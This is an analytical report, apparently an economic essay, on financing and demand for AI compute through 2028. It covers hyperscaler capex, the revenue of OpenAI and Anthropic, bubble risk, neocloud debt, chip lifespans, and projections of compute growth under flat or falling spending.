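| Anthropic pays for compute and infrastructure | Almost $10B | No |
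| OpenAI pays for compute | About $12.5B, a quarter of its 2026 budget | No |

Adding all four rows would give nearly $50 billion, but customers paid only $27 billion, a rate of about $108 billion a year. Hyperscalers also earn AI revenue directly from other businesses and consumers, but their accounts don't separate it clearly. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), but that includes ordinary cloud services and payments from Anthropic. If the hyperscalers earned as much from AI directly as the two labs did, the total would be about $216 billion a year.

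The $380 billion needed in 2028 is well above either figure, but the labs' combined revenue could come close. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030, which implies roughly $155 billion in 2028 if growth is steady. Anthropic's revenue would reach about $195 billion in 2028 if it grew 15% a quarter, about a third of its latest rate. The total would be about $350 billion, not counting what the hyperscalers earn directly. The labs could not pay all of that to cloud companies, since they also have to pay their staff.

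The spending through 2027 could pay for itself even if AI revenue grew much more slowly than it did in 2026. If revenue stopped growing at the end of 2026, the spending would lose a great deal of money. If hyperscalers spent another $1.4 trillion in 2028, they would need about $350 billion more in annual revenue to pay for it.

### The companies' case

Hyperscaler executives say they are spending so much because customers want more compute than the companies can supply. Alphabet's chief executive reported 82% growth in cloud revenue for the second quarter and attributed it to strong AI demand (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Growth rose to 103% in the third quarter. Google Cloud's head, Thomas Kurian, described "extraordinary demand" from AI labs, financial firms and other businesses, according to 凤凰网. Alphabet's revenue backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfill,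 is $567.7 billion.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company's cloud business could grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He admitted that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but said, "We can fund this plan."

Alphabet's accounts partly support this confidence. Changes in inventory, taxes, unpaid bills and similar items reduced its third-quarter cash by $17.4 billion, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion. But Alphabet's guidance implies capex of $63 to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. Even if cash from operations recovered to $50 billion, free cash flow would be more negative than in the third quarter.

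The backlog is less reassuring than its size suggests, because it depends heavily on a few labs. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google equals about a fifth of Alphabet's backlog, which also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. These contracts will bring in the promised revenue only if the customers can pay, and some of them still need investors' money to do so.

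Evidence about demand in late 2026 is mixed. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which suggests that it still had trouble finding enough compute. But the news site The Information has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which had been rising earlier in the year. If rates keep falling, owners will earn less from each chip, whether because new supply has caught up with demand or because customers want less compute than the executives believe.

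### What could stop the money by 2028

The bond market could probably cover the hyperscalers' shortfall in 2027. If their combined cash from operations grew by a fifth, from $700 billion to $840 billion, they would need to borrow $160 billion to fund $1 trillion of capex. American companies with good credit ratings have recently sold roughly $1.5 to $2 trillion of bonds a year, so this would be about a tenth of the market. If cash from operations grew by another fifth in 2028, to about $1 trillion, and capex rose 40%, to $1.4 trillion, the gap would be around $400 billion, or more than a fifth of the market.

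Investors limit how much they lend to any one company or industry, so they would probably demand higher interest well before they refused to lend. Labs, smaller cloud companies and project companies would seek money from many of the same investors. The hyperscalers could also cut dividends, which would leave shareholders with less cash, or sell new shares, which would shrink existing shareholders' stakes.

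Some shareholders already object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 7% in July after its first quarter of negative free cash flow, and 12.64% on the day after its October results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by issuing new shares, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has.

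Meta's financing plan will test how much more money shareholders will provide. Prokerala's *Meta outlines $95 billion AI financing plan* (2026) reports that Meta has launched only $35 billion of the plan, including $22.5 billion in common shares for which it will receive the money later. Meta will not start selling the remaining $60 billion before 2027 and has no agreement with buyers yet. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have expressed interest in $5 billion of the common shares but have not committed to buy.

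Shareholders have little formal power to stop Meta or Alphabet, because the founders control most of the votes. Meta would also raise its $60 billion by selling a new class of nonvoting shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*), though investors can still refuse to buy them. Amazon and Microsoft have no founder with a majority of the votes, so their boards are more exposed to shareholder pressure.

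Credit ratings matter less for the hyperscalers than for companies that depend on them. The hyperscalers entered the boom with very high ratings, and one downgrade would raise their interest costs only a little. A project company's bonds are often only as safe as its tenant, so if Meta's rating fell, lenders would charge more to finance another project like its Louisiana data center. OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies, which makes its borrowing expensive (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

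Refinancing is probably a bigger danger for smaller builders. Construction loans usually last only a few years before the borrower has to replace them with longer-term debt, so many loans from 2025 will come due around 2028. A builder whose tenant looks weak at that point might not find a new lender. Hyperion's owners don't face this problem because their bonds run until 2049. Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic expires in May 2029, 30 months after the IPO.

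If the money runs short by 2028, the most likely reason is that OpenAI's revenue stayed below plan. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's fourth-quarter performance was nearly 20% below internal expectations and that its annualized revenue had hardly changed since September. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of $25 billion, and $40 billion in 2027, down from $57 billion. The two-year total has therefore risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, but the 2027 figure assumes that revenue will triple.

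OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If it burns $15 billion in the fourth quarter and $40 billion in 2027, it will start 2028 with about $75 billion. Its July projections imply an average burn of about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030. At that rate, it would have about $10 billion left at the end of 2028. If revenue were 20% below plan in both 2027 and 2028 and costs stayed the same, the money would run out in the summer of 2028.

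OpenAI would try to raise more money long before then, but it is already struggling to do so. It has cut its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered the valuation it is seeking, but still hasn't closed the round. It could also spend less by delaying contracts or training fewer models, and its suppliers might accept lower payments over a longer period rather than lose a customer.

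If OpenAI cut its spending, the effect on the build-out would depend on whether other customers wanted the compute. In 2026, Anthropic, which was paying high prices for short-term capacity, might have rented a large part of it. In 2028, cloud companies might have more trouble replacing a customer that owed them about $175 billion a year. They would probably order fewer chips until they had filled the data centers they already owned.

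## Is AI investment a bubble, and what would a crash leave in place?

AI investment is probably a bubble in part. By December 2026, the shares and debts of the smaller cloud companies looked like a bubble that had begun to burst, while the evidence on the hyperscalers' much larger spending was mixed. A crash would leave nearly all installed chips running, some under new owners. It would do the most damage to the chips and data centers planned for the following years.

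### What counts as a bubble

A good test of whether AI investment is a bubble is whether the assets earn back their cost, plus a normal return, before they wear out. Some economists instead look for a price pattern, such as a doubling followed by a halving within a few years, but they can apply that test only afterward, and it doesn't settle whether the investment was a mistake. To pass the first test, the roughly $2.2 trillion that the four hyperscalers will have spent from 2025 through 2027 would need to generate about $380 billion in AI revenue in 2028. If revenue falls far short and doesn't catch up while the chips are still useful, the spending was a bubble even if share prices never crash.

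The word "crash" can refer to three different events:

| Event | What to measure | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fall in share prices | Stock indexes | Has happened, and partly reversed |
| A fall in new investment | Capex and chip orders | Not visible yet in the hyperscalers' plans |
| A fall in usable compute | Chips in operation | No sign of it, with the stock growing about 2.6x a year |

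S&P 500 companies lost about $8 trillion of market value in the six weeks after October 6, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*. They regained about $3 trillion in one day, November 23, when Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned. Earlier in November, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% in a day because investors feared that the Democrats' election victory would delay data center construction, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the capacity due to open in the United States in 2028. The sell-off is weak evidence of a bubble because investors were reacting to politics and Nvidia's leadership as well as to doubts about AI profits.

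A fall in share prices reduces investment only if companies need shareholders' money or shareholders can force them to spend less. Meta's shares lost about 64% of their value in 2022, yet its capex rose that year from about $19 billion to $32 billion. The hyperscalers depend more on outside money now than they did then. They also issued their latest guidance in late October, before the worst of the sell-off, so it is too early to say whether the sell-off has changed their plans.

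If investment falls, total compute will still grow, though more slowly, as long as companies buy more chips than they retire. Owners have little reason to switch off the chips they already have. An Nvidia H200 uses about 15 cents of electricity an hour, including cooling. If space, staff and repairs bring the running cost to 50 cents an hour, the rent could fall 90% from its late November level of $6.53 an hour and still cover it.

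### The case for a bubble

Official warnings focus on how companies are financing the build-out. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion. The Bank thinks these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

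Nvidia's support for its customers is a good example of circular financing. Nvidia invests in neoclouds, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips, and they buy chips from Nvidia. It also promises to pay some of the neoclouds' landlords if the neoclouds default, and to rent capacity itself. By July 2026, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of such guarantees and commitments, on top of more than $7 billion of investments (Michael Parekh, 2026, *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, drawing on The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*). If the neoclouds' customers stopped paying, Nvidia would have to honor these promises just as its sales fell.

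In January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reported that private lenders were charging AI companies about the same interest as they charged other borrowers, while shareholders were paying prices that assumed extraordinary growth. The BIS concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the profits. The International Monetary Fund estimated the same month that even a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would reduce world growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

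None of the three institutions predicted a crash. They look for ways losses could spread. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, counts profits that arrive late among the risks, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Loans come due on fixed dates, so a company whose revenue arrives two years late may default even if AI eventually earns what its builders hope.

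Demand is also concentrated in very few companies. OpenAI's compute commitments and Anthropic's firm ones total about $1.4 trillion, about 13 times what customers now pay the two labs in a year. Both labs can meet their commitments only if business spending on AI keeps growing fast, and there are signs that this growth is slowing. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) explains that companies are using far more AI, but prices have fallen so fast that their spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. Ramp sees only its own customers' spending, but OpenAI's revenue has been flat since September, which fits this pattern.

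There are signs of oversupply besides the unsold Nvidia servers. Brokers think some AI startups rented more servers than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. SpaceX cut its hourly rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip to between $10 and $12 (Parekh 2026, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200 chips.

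### The case against

Chip rents were still high after these cuts. SpaceX's new price for small customers is about what Anthropic and Google already paid, and rents for the B200, a common Blackwell chip, had risen 48% since late August. SpaceX is asking about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate, for the H200s that Anthropic gave up.

Even $5 an hour would be very profitable. Dean's and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that an H200 bought in 2025 cost about $29,000, including its share of servers and networking. The table assumes that customers rent the chip for 80% of the year and that it costs 50 cents an hour to run, and it leaves out interest.

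| Rent per hour | Yearly income after running costs | Time to earn back $29,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $6.53 | $41,400 | 8 months |
| $5.00 | $30,700 | 11 months |
| $3.00 | $16,600 | 21 months |
| $1.50 | $6,100 | 4 years and 9 months |

A fall in H200 rents to $3 would not be unusual. Spot rents for the H100 dropped about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026). A similar drop would bring H200 rents to about $2.80, and an owner without much debt would still earn back the purchase price in about two years. At $1.50, the chip might become obsolete before the owner earned that back. These are short-term rents, though, and labs rent most of their compute on longer contracts, often at lower prices.

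Tenants also signed $1.3 trillion of data center leases between January and mid-October 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), which counts 60 GW of data centers under construction. More than 24 GW, at just 40 campuses, was at an advanced stage and due in 2027. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the world will add 43 GW that year, while the investor Brad Gerstner guessed 25 GW. The 47 million H100e still needed to match *AI 2027* would take at most 36 GW, so the capacity SemiAnalysis forecasts would be enough, but Gerstner's guess might fall short. The leases are better evidence of the tenants' plans than of final demand, because many of the tenants are the same few companies whose ability to pay is in doubt.

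Customer revenue is the best evidence against a bubble. Customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic $27 billion in the third quarter, and that money came from outside the circular financing among AI companies. Nvidia's quarterly revenue passed $100 billion for the first time, but this is weak evidence because that money is a cost of the build-out, not a return on it. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue keeps growing, even much more slowly than in 2026, the hyperscalers' spending through 2027 could still pay for itself.

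Phillips argues that the industry's basic costs are rising relative to its prices, because chip rents have risen while the price of AI output has plunged. According to Parekh, Anthropic's prices per token (a short piece of text, the unit labs sell) fell 49% while rents for B200 chips rose 48% over about the same period. A lab paying market rent would need 2.9 times as many tokens from each hour of chip time to keep the same margin. But labs keep finding ways to produce more tokens per chip, and Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was only about 3% of its revenue. Rising rents and falling prices therefore do put pressure on the margins of anyone renting at short notice, but they haven't made the leading lab's business hopeless.

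### Railways and telecoms

Investors lost fortunes in the earlier British railway and American telecom booms, but the public still had the infrastructure afterward. The railway figures below rely partly on estimates by the economic historian Brian Mitchell, and the telecom investment figures come from the trade association USTelecom.

| | British railways | American telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share prices | About two thirds, 1845 to 1850 | 78% for the Nasdaq, 2000 to 2002 |
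| Peak investment | Over £40 million in 1847, nearly 7% of GDP | About $118 billion in 2000 |
| Fall in investment | Roughly three quarters by the early 1850s | About half by 2003 |
| What stayed in use | Most of the lines that companies finished | The networks, though most new fiber sat unused for years |
| Recovery | Next construction boom in the 1860s | Investment still below its 2000 peak in 2022 |

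Railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending peaked two years later, because companies had contracts to finish and could demand further payments from shareholders who had bought partly paid shares. Companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament had authorized. Even so, the network grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and passenger numbers roughly doubled. Larger railway companies bought many of the weaker ones cheaply.

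The telecom crash did more harm to suppliers. Revenue at Corning, the largest maker of optical fiber, fell from $7.1 billion in 2000 to $3.2 billion in 2002 and didn't pass its 2000 level until 2011. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, went bankrupt in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The network kept running throughout, and American internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year while investment collapsed.

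The comparison with railways and fiber gives reason for optimism about existing compute, but much less about later growth. Track and fiber can go unused for decades and still work. AI chips last perhaps four to six years, so a chip that sits idle for two years loses a large part of its useful life, and better chips come out in the meantime. An AI data center's buildings, substations and grid connections, however, should still be useful in the 2040s.

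Feeley argues that most of what lenders recover from failed neoclouds will therefore be sites with working power connections. That seems right, but these sites would save later builders less than old railway lines saved later railway builders. A company given an empty 1 GW site would still have to spend around $37 billion on chips and other short-lived equipment, although it might avoid several years of waiting for power.

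AI also differs from telecoms in how much capacity is in use. By widely quoted estimates, telecom companies were using less than a tenth of their fiber in 2002. Most AI chips are busy, despite the recent reports of surplus servers, so demand would have to fall a long way before a similar share sat idle.

### How a crash would spread

The neoclouds would probably fail first, because they have large debts and little other income. Bond investors already see a high risk that CoreWeave will default. Its bonds fell to distressed levels in October, according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), and by November 5 it cost a record $12.68 a year to insure $100 of its debt against default. If lenders expect to recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, that price implies roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year, or somewhat less because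 insurers also charge for bearing the risk.

CoreWeave's chips could keep running even if the company went bankrupt. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes how the company takes out a separate loan for each large contract and uses the customer's payments to repay that loan first. The lenders would have good reason to keep the data center open so that those payments continue. The parent company pays its bondholders and suppliers from what remains after the loan payments. CoreWeave says it can avoid selling new unsecured bonds through 2027, partly because it expects about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months. That plan works only while customers are willing to pay in advance.

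The buyers would be companies that can still borrow. Elon Musk, quoted by Feeley, expects widespread failures and mergers among the more than 200 neoclouds, and says that SpaceX has raised $40 billion of debt for chips because it also earns money from rockets and satellites. He competes with the neoclouds and might buy their assets, but the bond prices support his basic point. Hyperscalers could buy too, although some already have negative free cash flow.

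Rents would then fall further. A new owner who paid $9,000 for an H200 could charge $1.50 an hour and earn the money back in about 18 months. A competitor who had borrowed to buy the same chip for $29,000 could not charge so little and still repay the loan. More neoclouds would default, and their lenders would sell more chips.

A crash would quickly reduce chip makers' sales, which depend on how much compute customers want to add. If customers wanted to add half as much as planned, orders would halve even though total compute was still growing. Orders would fall further if customers took over bankrupt companies' chips before ordering new ones. In June, the bank JPMorgan forecast that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and manufacturers have planned factories around that kind of growth. If TSMC and the memory companies postponed their new factories,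 they would need two years or more to add the capacity once demand returned.

### Cheaper compute, but no money for the next generation

A frontier lab with steady revenue would benefit at first. Suppose it spends $50 billion a year on compute, 60% under fixed contracts and 40% at market prices. If rents halved, the same budget would buy 40% more compute. A lab would gain faster if its contracts were flexible, like SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google, which let either side leave on 90 days' notice. But Anthropic would still owe most of its minimum payments to Google and Amazon, and competition would probably force it to pass some of its savings on to customers.

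The same low rents would make it hard to finance new data centers. A lab that wanted 5 GW of next-generation chips would need someone to spend about $250 billion before the site earned anything. Borrowing that much costs $15 billion a year at 6% interest and $30 billion at 12%, which is still below the yield of over 15% that investors demanded on CoreWeave's bonds in October. Lenders who had just lost money on AI might refuse to lend at any interest rate. A builder would also have to compete for tenants with owners who had bought their chips at a third of the original cost.

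Secondhand chips are only a partial substitute for new ones. They are good for serving customers and running many separate experiments, but they use more power for the same work, and chips from bankrupt neoclouds would be spread over many sites. A lab planning its largest training run would prefer new chips linked together in a few places.

Google DeepMind would have the best chance of getting them, because Alphabet earns most of its money outside AI. Anthropic has cash from its IPO but couldn't pay for several gigawatts on its own. OpenAI would be in the most danger, especially if its own missed revenue targets had started the crash. Most of the data centers due in 2027 would probably still open, since builders had already installed cooling and electrical equipment at many of them by October 2026. A crash in 2027 would therefore cut the supply of new compute mainly in 2028 and 2029.

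## How fast would compute grow if spending levelled off?

If companies spent exactly as much on AI chips in 2027 as in 2026, the world's AI compute would still grow by about 1.8x to 1.9x that year. Growth would then slow toward the rate at which chips get cheaper, perhaps 1.3x to 1.5x a year. The leading labs' compute growth would slow more, because it has come partly from taking a larger share of the world's compute, and that can't go on for long.

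### Why level spending still adds compute

Level spending keeps adding chips to the ones already running, and the same budget buys more compute each year.

As an illustration, suppose the world has 60 million H100e at the end of 2026, including 40 million that companies bought that year, and each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year as it did the year before. (The measured growth rates suggest a little over 50 million in total and about 33 million bought that year.) If spending stays flat, companies buy 52 million H100e in 2027 and 68 million in 2028.

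| Chip spending | Added in 2027 | Growth of stock in 2027 | Added in 2028 | Growth of stock in 2028 | Eventual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 70% a year | 88M | 2.47x | 195M | 2.32x | 2.21x |
| Stays flat | 52M | 1.87x | 68M | 1.60x | 1.3x |
| Halves in 2027, then stays flat | 26M | 1.43x | 34M | 1.39x | 1.3x |
| Halves every year | 26M | 1.43x | 17M | 1.20x | None |

The last column is growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance. The total stock of compute would take several years to settle to that growth rate, because the stock at the end of 2026 is still small compared with what companies buy in a year. Even if companies halved their spending in 2027, they would add more compute that year than existed worldwide at the end of 2025.

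Growth in the number of operations the world's chips can perform in a year would slow even later, because that number depends on the average stock during the year. With flat spending, the average stock would rise from 40 million H100e in 2026 to 86 million in 2027, so AI developers as a group could do more than twice as much computing in the first year after spending stopped growing as in the year before.

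This also changes how much spending the *AI 2027* scenario would require. Using the measured figures instead of the round ones, flat spending would bring the stock to about 96 million H100e at the end of 2027, just short of the 100 million that Dean forecast. By the end of 2028 it would reach about 150 million, well below the 200 million his numbers imply. Chip spending would therefore have to rise further to get close to his 2028 figure, but not his 2027 one.

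### How much more a dollar buys

The 1.3x in the example is a cautious assumption. Epoch AI finds that the compute bought per dollar of chip spending has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 1.36x to 1.66x. At 1.49x, the stock of compute would grow 1.99x in 2027 and 1.74x in 2028 if spending stayed flat. If compute per dollar didn't improve at all, the stock would grow 1.67x and then 1.40x.

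No single year is likely to match the average. Chips bought in 2024 were only 23% better value than those bought in 2023. The improvement in 2025 was 91%, mainly because buyers had switched to Blackwell. The measurement covers only chips, so it misses increases in the price of servers and networking.

If spending levelled off, chip prices might fall, because Nvidia earns a large profit on each chip and might have to accept less. A one-time price cut of 25% would let a flat budget buy a third more chips, and the stock of compute in the example would then grow about 2.2x in 2027. Over a longer period, though, chips might improve more slowly, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales and might stop raising research budgets if sales stopped growing. That would matter little by 2028, since companies would have designed that year's chips well before then.

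### When old chips retire

The example assumes that chips run forever. Dropping that assumption makes little difference through 2028, because most of the chips are new. Of the 60 million H100e, companies bought 40 million in 2026, about 13 million in 2025 and about 7 million before that.

| Owners retire chips after | Stock at the end of 2027 | Growth in 2027 | Stock at the end of 2028 | Growth in 2028 |
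|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 112M | 1.87x | 180M | 1.60x |
| Four years | 110M | 1.83x | 173M | 1.57x |
| Three years | 105M | 1.75x | 160M | 1.52x |
| Two years | 92M | 1.53x | 120M | 1.30x |

Cloud companies' past use of chips is hard to reconcile with a two-year life, though a life that short would matter a great deal. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft retired older Nvidia chips after roughly seven to nine years, for reasons other than failure. At a supercomputing center in Illinois, staff replaced 0.36% of A100 chips and 0.82% of H100 chips a year. The H100 figure is a weak guide to how those chips will age because it comes from only two replacements in less than five months.

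Zeoli also traces the much higher failure rate that people often quote, about 9% a year, to a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that chip and memory faults interrupted 220 times in 54 days. But that rate counts interruptions, and engineers can fix most memory errors by restarting the job.

*Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), argues that AI chips last one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who said that heat and electrical stress wear out busy chips within three years. It also argues that competition makes chips obsolete sooner, since Blackwell runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100. The replacement records contradict the claim about wear. Obsolescence is a more serious problem, but replacing an old chip with a better one increases the compute at that site.

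Customers also still rent old chips. CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for A100 chips, which date from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Customers signed those contracts during a shortage and might not sign similar ones in a glut.

Investors also disagree about depreciation. Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 because they overestimate how long their chips last. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the fact that an old chip still works doesn't prove the accounting is right or the investment paid off. If Burry is right, the companies are less profitable than they look and may buy fewer chips later, but the chips they already own will keep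 running.

The stock of compute would shrink only if several things went wrong together. If spending halved in 2027 and stayed at that level, and owners retired every chip after two years, the stock would still grow by about 10% in 2027 but fall by about 9% in 2028.

Developers stop using chips for the largest training runs much earlier than they retire them. Epoch AI found that five recent chip designs were last used to train one of the ten largest models a median of 3.9 years after release. By 2028 or 2029, many of the H100s counted in the world total will probably be serving customers or running small experiments.

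### The labs' share of world compute

Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the leading labs' compute can grow faster than the world's total for only a few more years. If the labs' compute kept growing 4x a year and the world's 3x, two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five.

Their share may be rising faster than that. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 18% of the 16 million probably in operation. If both quadrupled their compute in 2026, as outside forecasts of their power capacity suggest, they would end the year with nearly 12 million of perhaps 40 million in operation, or about 30%. Two more years at that pace would bring their share close to 80% by the end of 2028.

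They would probably struggle to get more chips well before then. Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI division add up to another 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and those companies want to grow too. Google and Meta also need chips for advertising and recommendations, and other customers hold long contracts for much of the rest. A lab can sometimes rent a data center, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 from a competitor, but only a limited number of owners would rather collect rent than use the chips themselves.

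Once the labs' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. You calculates that growing 4x a year would then require capex to more than double every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Doubling from $1 trillion in 2027 would mean $4 trillion in 2029, or close to 4% of the world's current economic output. The required spending is probably higher, because if a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, spending has to grow about 3.1x a year for compute to grow 4x. Even at the measured rate of 1.49x, it has to grow 2.7x. You thinks spending could feasibly grow like this only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

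Until then, a rising share could hide much of a spending slowdown. If world chip spending stayed flat in 2027 and 2028 and the two labs raised their share from 30% to 50%, their compute would still grow about 2.2x a year. That would be a sharp drop from 4x, but still much faster than people might expect with flat industry spending.

### Longer waits at larger scales

In 2025, Epoch AI gave another reason to expect slower growth, one that would apply even if investors were willing to spend far more. Investors don't know what a much larger AI system will earn, so they prefer to increase spending in steps and see the results of each step before deciding on the next. As the steps get larger, the time between planning a project and using its compute gets longer.

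| What a lab needs | Rough investment | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30M | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30M to $1B | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3B | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10B to $30B | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30B | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300B | 4 to 5 years |

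Suppose an investor triples its spending each time it sees good results from the previous round. If a round takes one year, spending grows 3x a year. If it takes two, spending grows only 1.7x a year, and if it takes three, 1.4x. The investor is just as optimistic in all three cases.

Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the wait for a new cluster. At the growth rate of the time, about 2.2x a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer waits would delay that to around 2035, although the effect could plausibly be half as large.

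So far the slowdown hasn't arrived. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Construction has also been faster than expected. The 2025 analysis projected that Meta's Hyperion campus would pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, projects that the campus will have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. It gives a build time of about two years for a gigawatt data center, at the fast end of the range in the table.

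Labs and cloud companies have also stopped waiting for results between rounds. Anthropic's and Google's huge contracts let suppliers start building before anyone knows what the previous round will earn. The argument was therefore too pessimistic about data centers, at least while investors remained confident. It fits chip factories better, because they still take years to build. If investors become more cautious, they may go back to waiting for results, and each wait will be longer than it was in 2023.

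### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, made the best-known argument that money will run out at the end of the decade. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he calculates that the computing power of the largest system a company uses to train a model grows about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year, from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned for 2026. Better price-performance accounts for about 1.4x of the annual growth, and higher spending for the rest.

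He then extended the spending trend from the Abilene system, which would cost about $25 billion, to systems costing about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered the 2028 system "borderline plausible" and the 2030 one out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. The training systems of 2028 would have about 2,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's. If spending stopped rising after that, computing power would grow only 1.4x a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

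Commenters on the essay thought this was too slow. One multiplied growth in chip production of 1.3x a year by growth in chip efficiency of 1.2x, and got about 1.55x a year. Nesov reached the same figure by allowing spending to rise about 10% a year as AI companies got richer, which brought the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. But he imagined a painful bust in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level.

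The drop from 3.55x to 1.55x is much steeper than the slowdown in the example above, mainly because Nesov is measuring a company's largest training system, not the world's stock of chips. Old chips stay in the world's stock, so level spending adds to it. Nesov assumes that a company replaces its largest training system with a new one each time, so a fixed budget gains only from cheaper chips. In practice, a lab could also link new chips to recent ones or give a larger share of its compute to one run. Training compute could then grow faster than he projects for a few years, leaving less compute for experiments and customers.

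Several of his 2025 premises look different now. For example, he doubted that reasoning training, in which models practice on problems with checkable answers, would produce many new abilities. But the best scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. This faster progress makes it more likely that AI will earn enough for spending to keep growing.

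AI companies also have much more money than Nesov allowed for. In 2025 he assumed a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion a year in capex, but Alphabet spent $51 billion in a single quarter of 2026. The richest companies now look able to afford a $140 billion training system in 2028, which had seemed borderline.

Building it on time looks harder. Colossus 2, at an estimated 1.5 million H100e, is somewhat larger than the Abilene system he described for 2026. But his 2028 system would have about 15 million H100e, four times what Hyperion should have in January 2028 and about as much as OpenAI plans to have in total by the end of 2027. A developer would have to link several sites and reserve most of that compute for training. So the largest training systems may fall behind his trend before money becomes the limit.

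Later events haven't made the $770 billion system much more plausible, since it would cost more than the four hyperscalers' combined capex for 2026.

### Telling a built-in slowdown from a failure

The arithmetic therefore implies some slowing even if AI meets its customers' expectations. In the example, the world's stock of compute triples in 2026, then grows 1.87x in 2027 and 1.60x in 2028, although nobody cancels an order and each year's purchases are the largest ever. The leading labs' compute would grow more slowly at the same time, as they ran out of compute to take over from other users.

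A slowdown caused by failure would begin with customers paying less than investors expected, and companies would then cut their orders. By 2028 this slowdown could be hard to recognize from the growth of the stock of compute alone. The stock would grow 1.60x that year with flat spending and 1.39x with halved spending, a difference within the error of the estimates.

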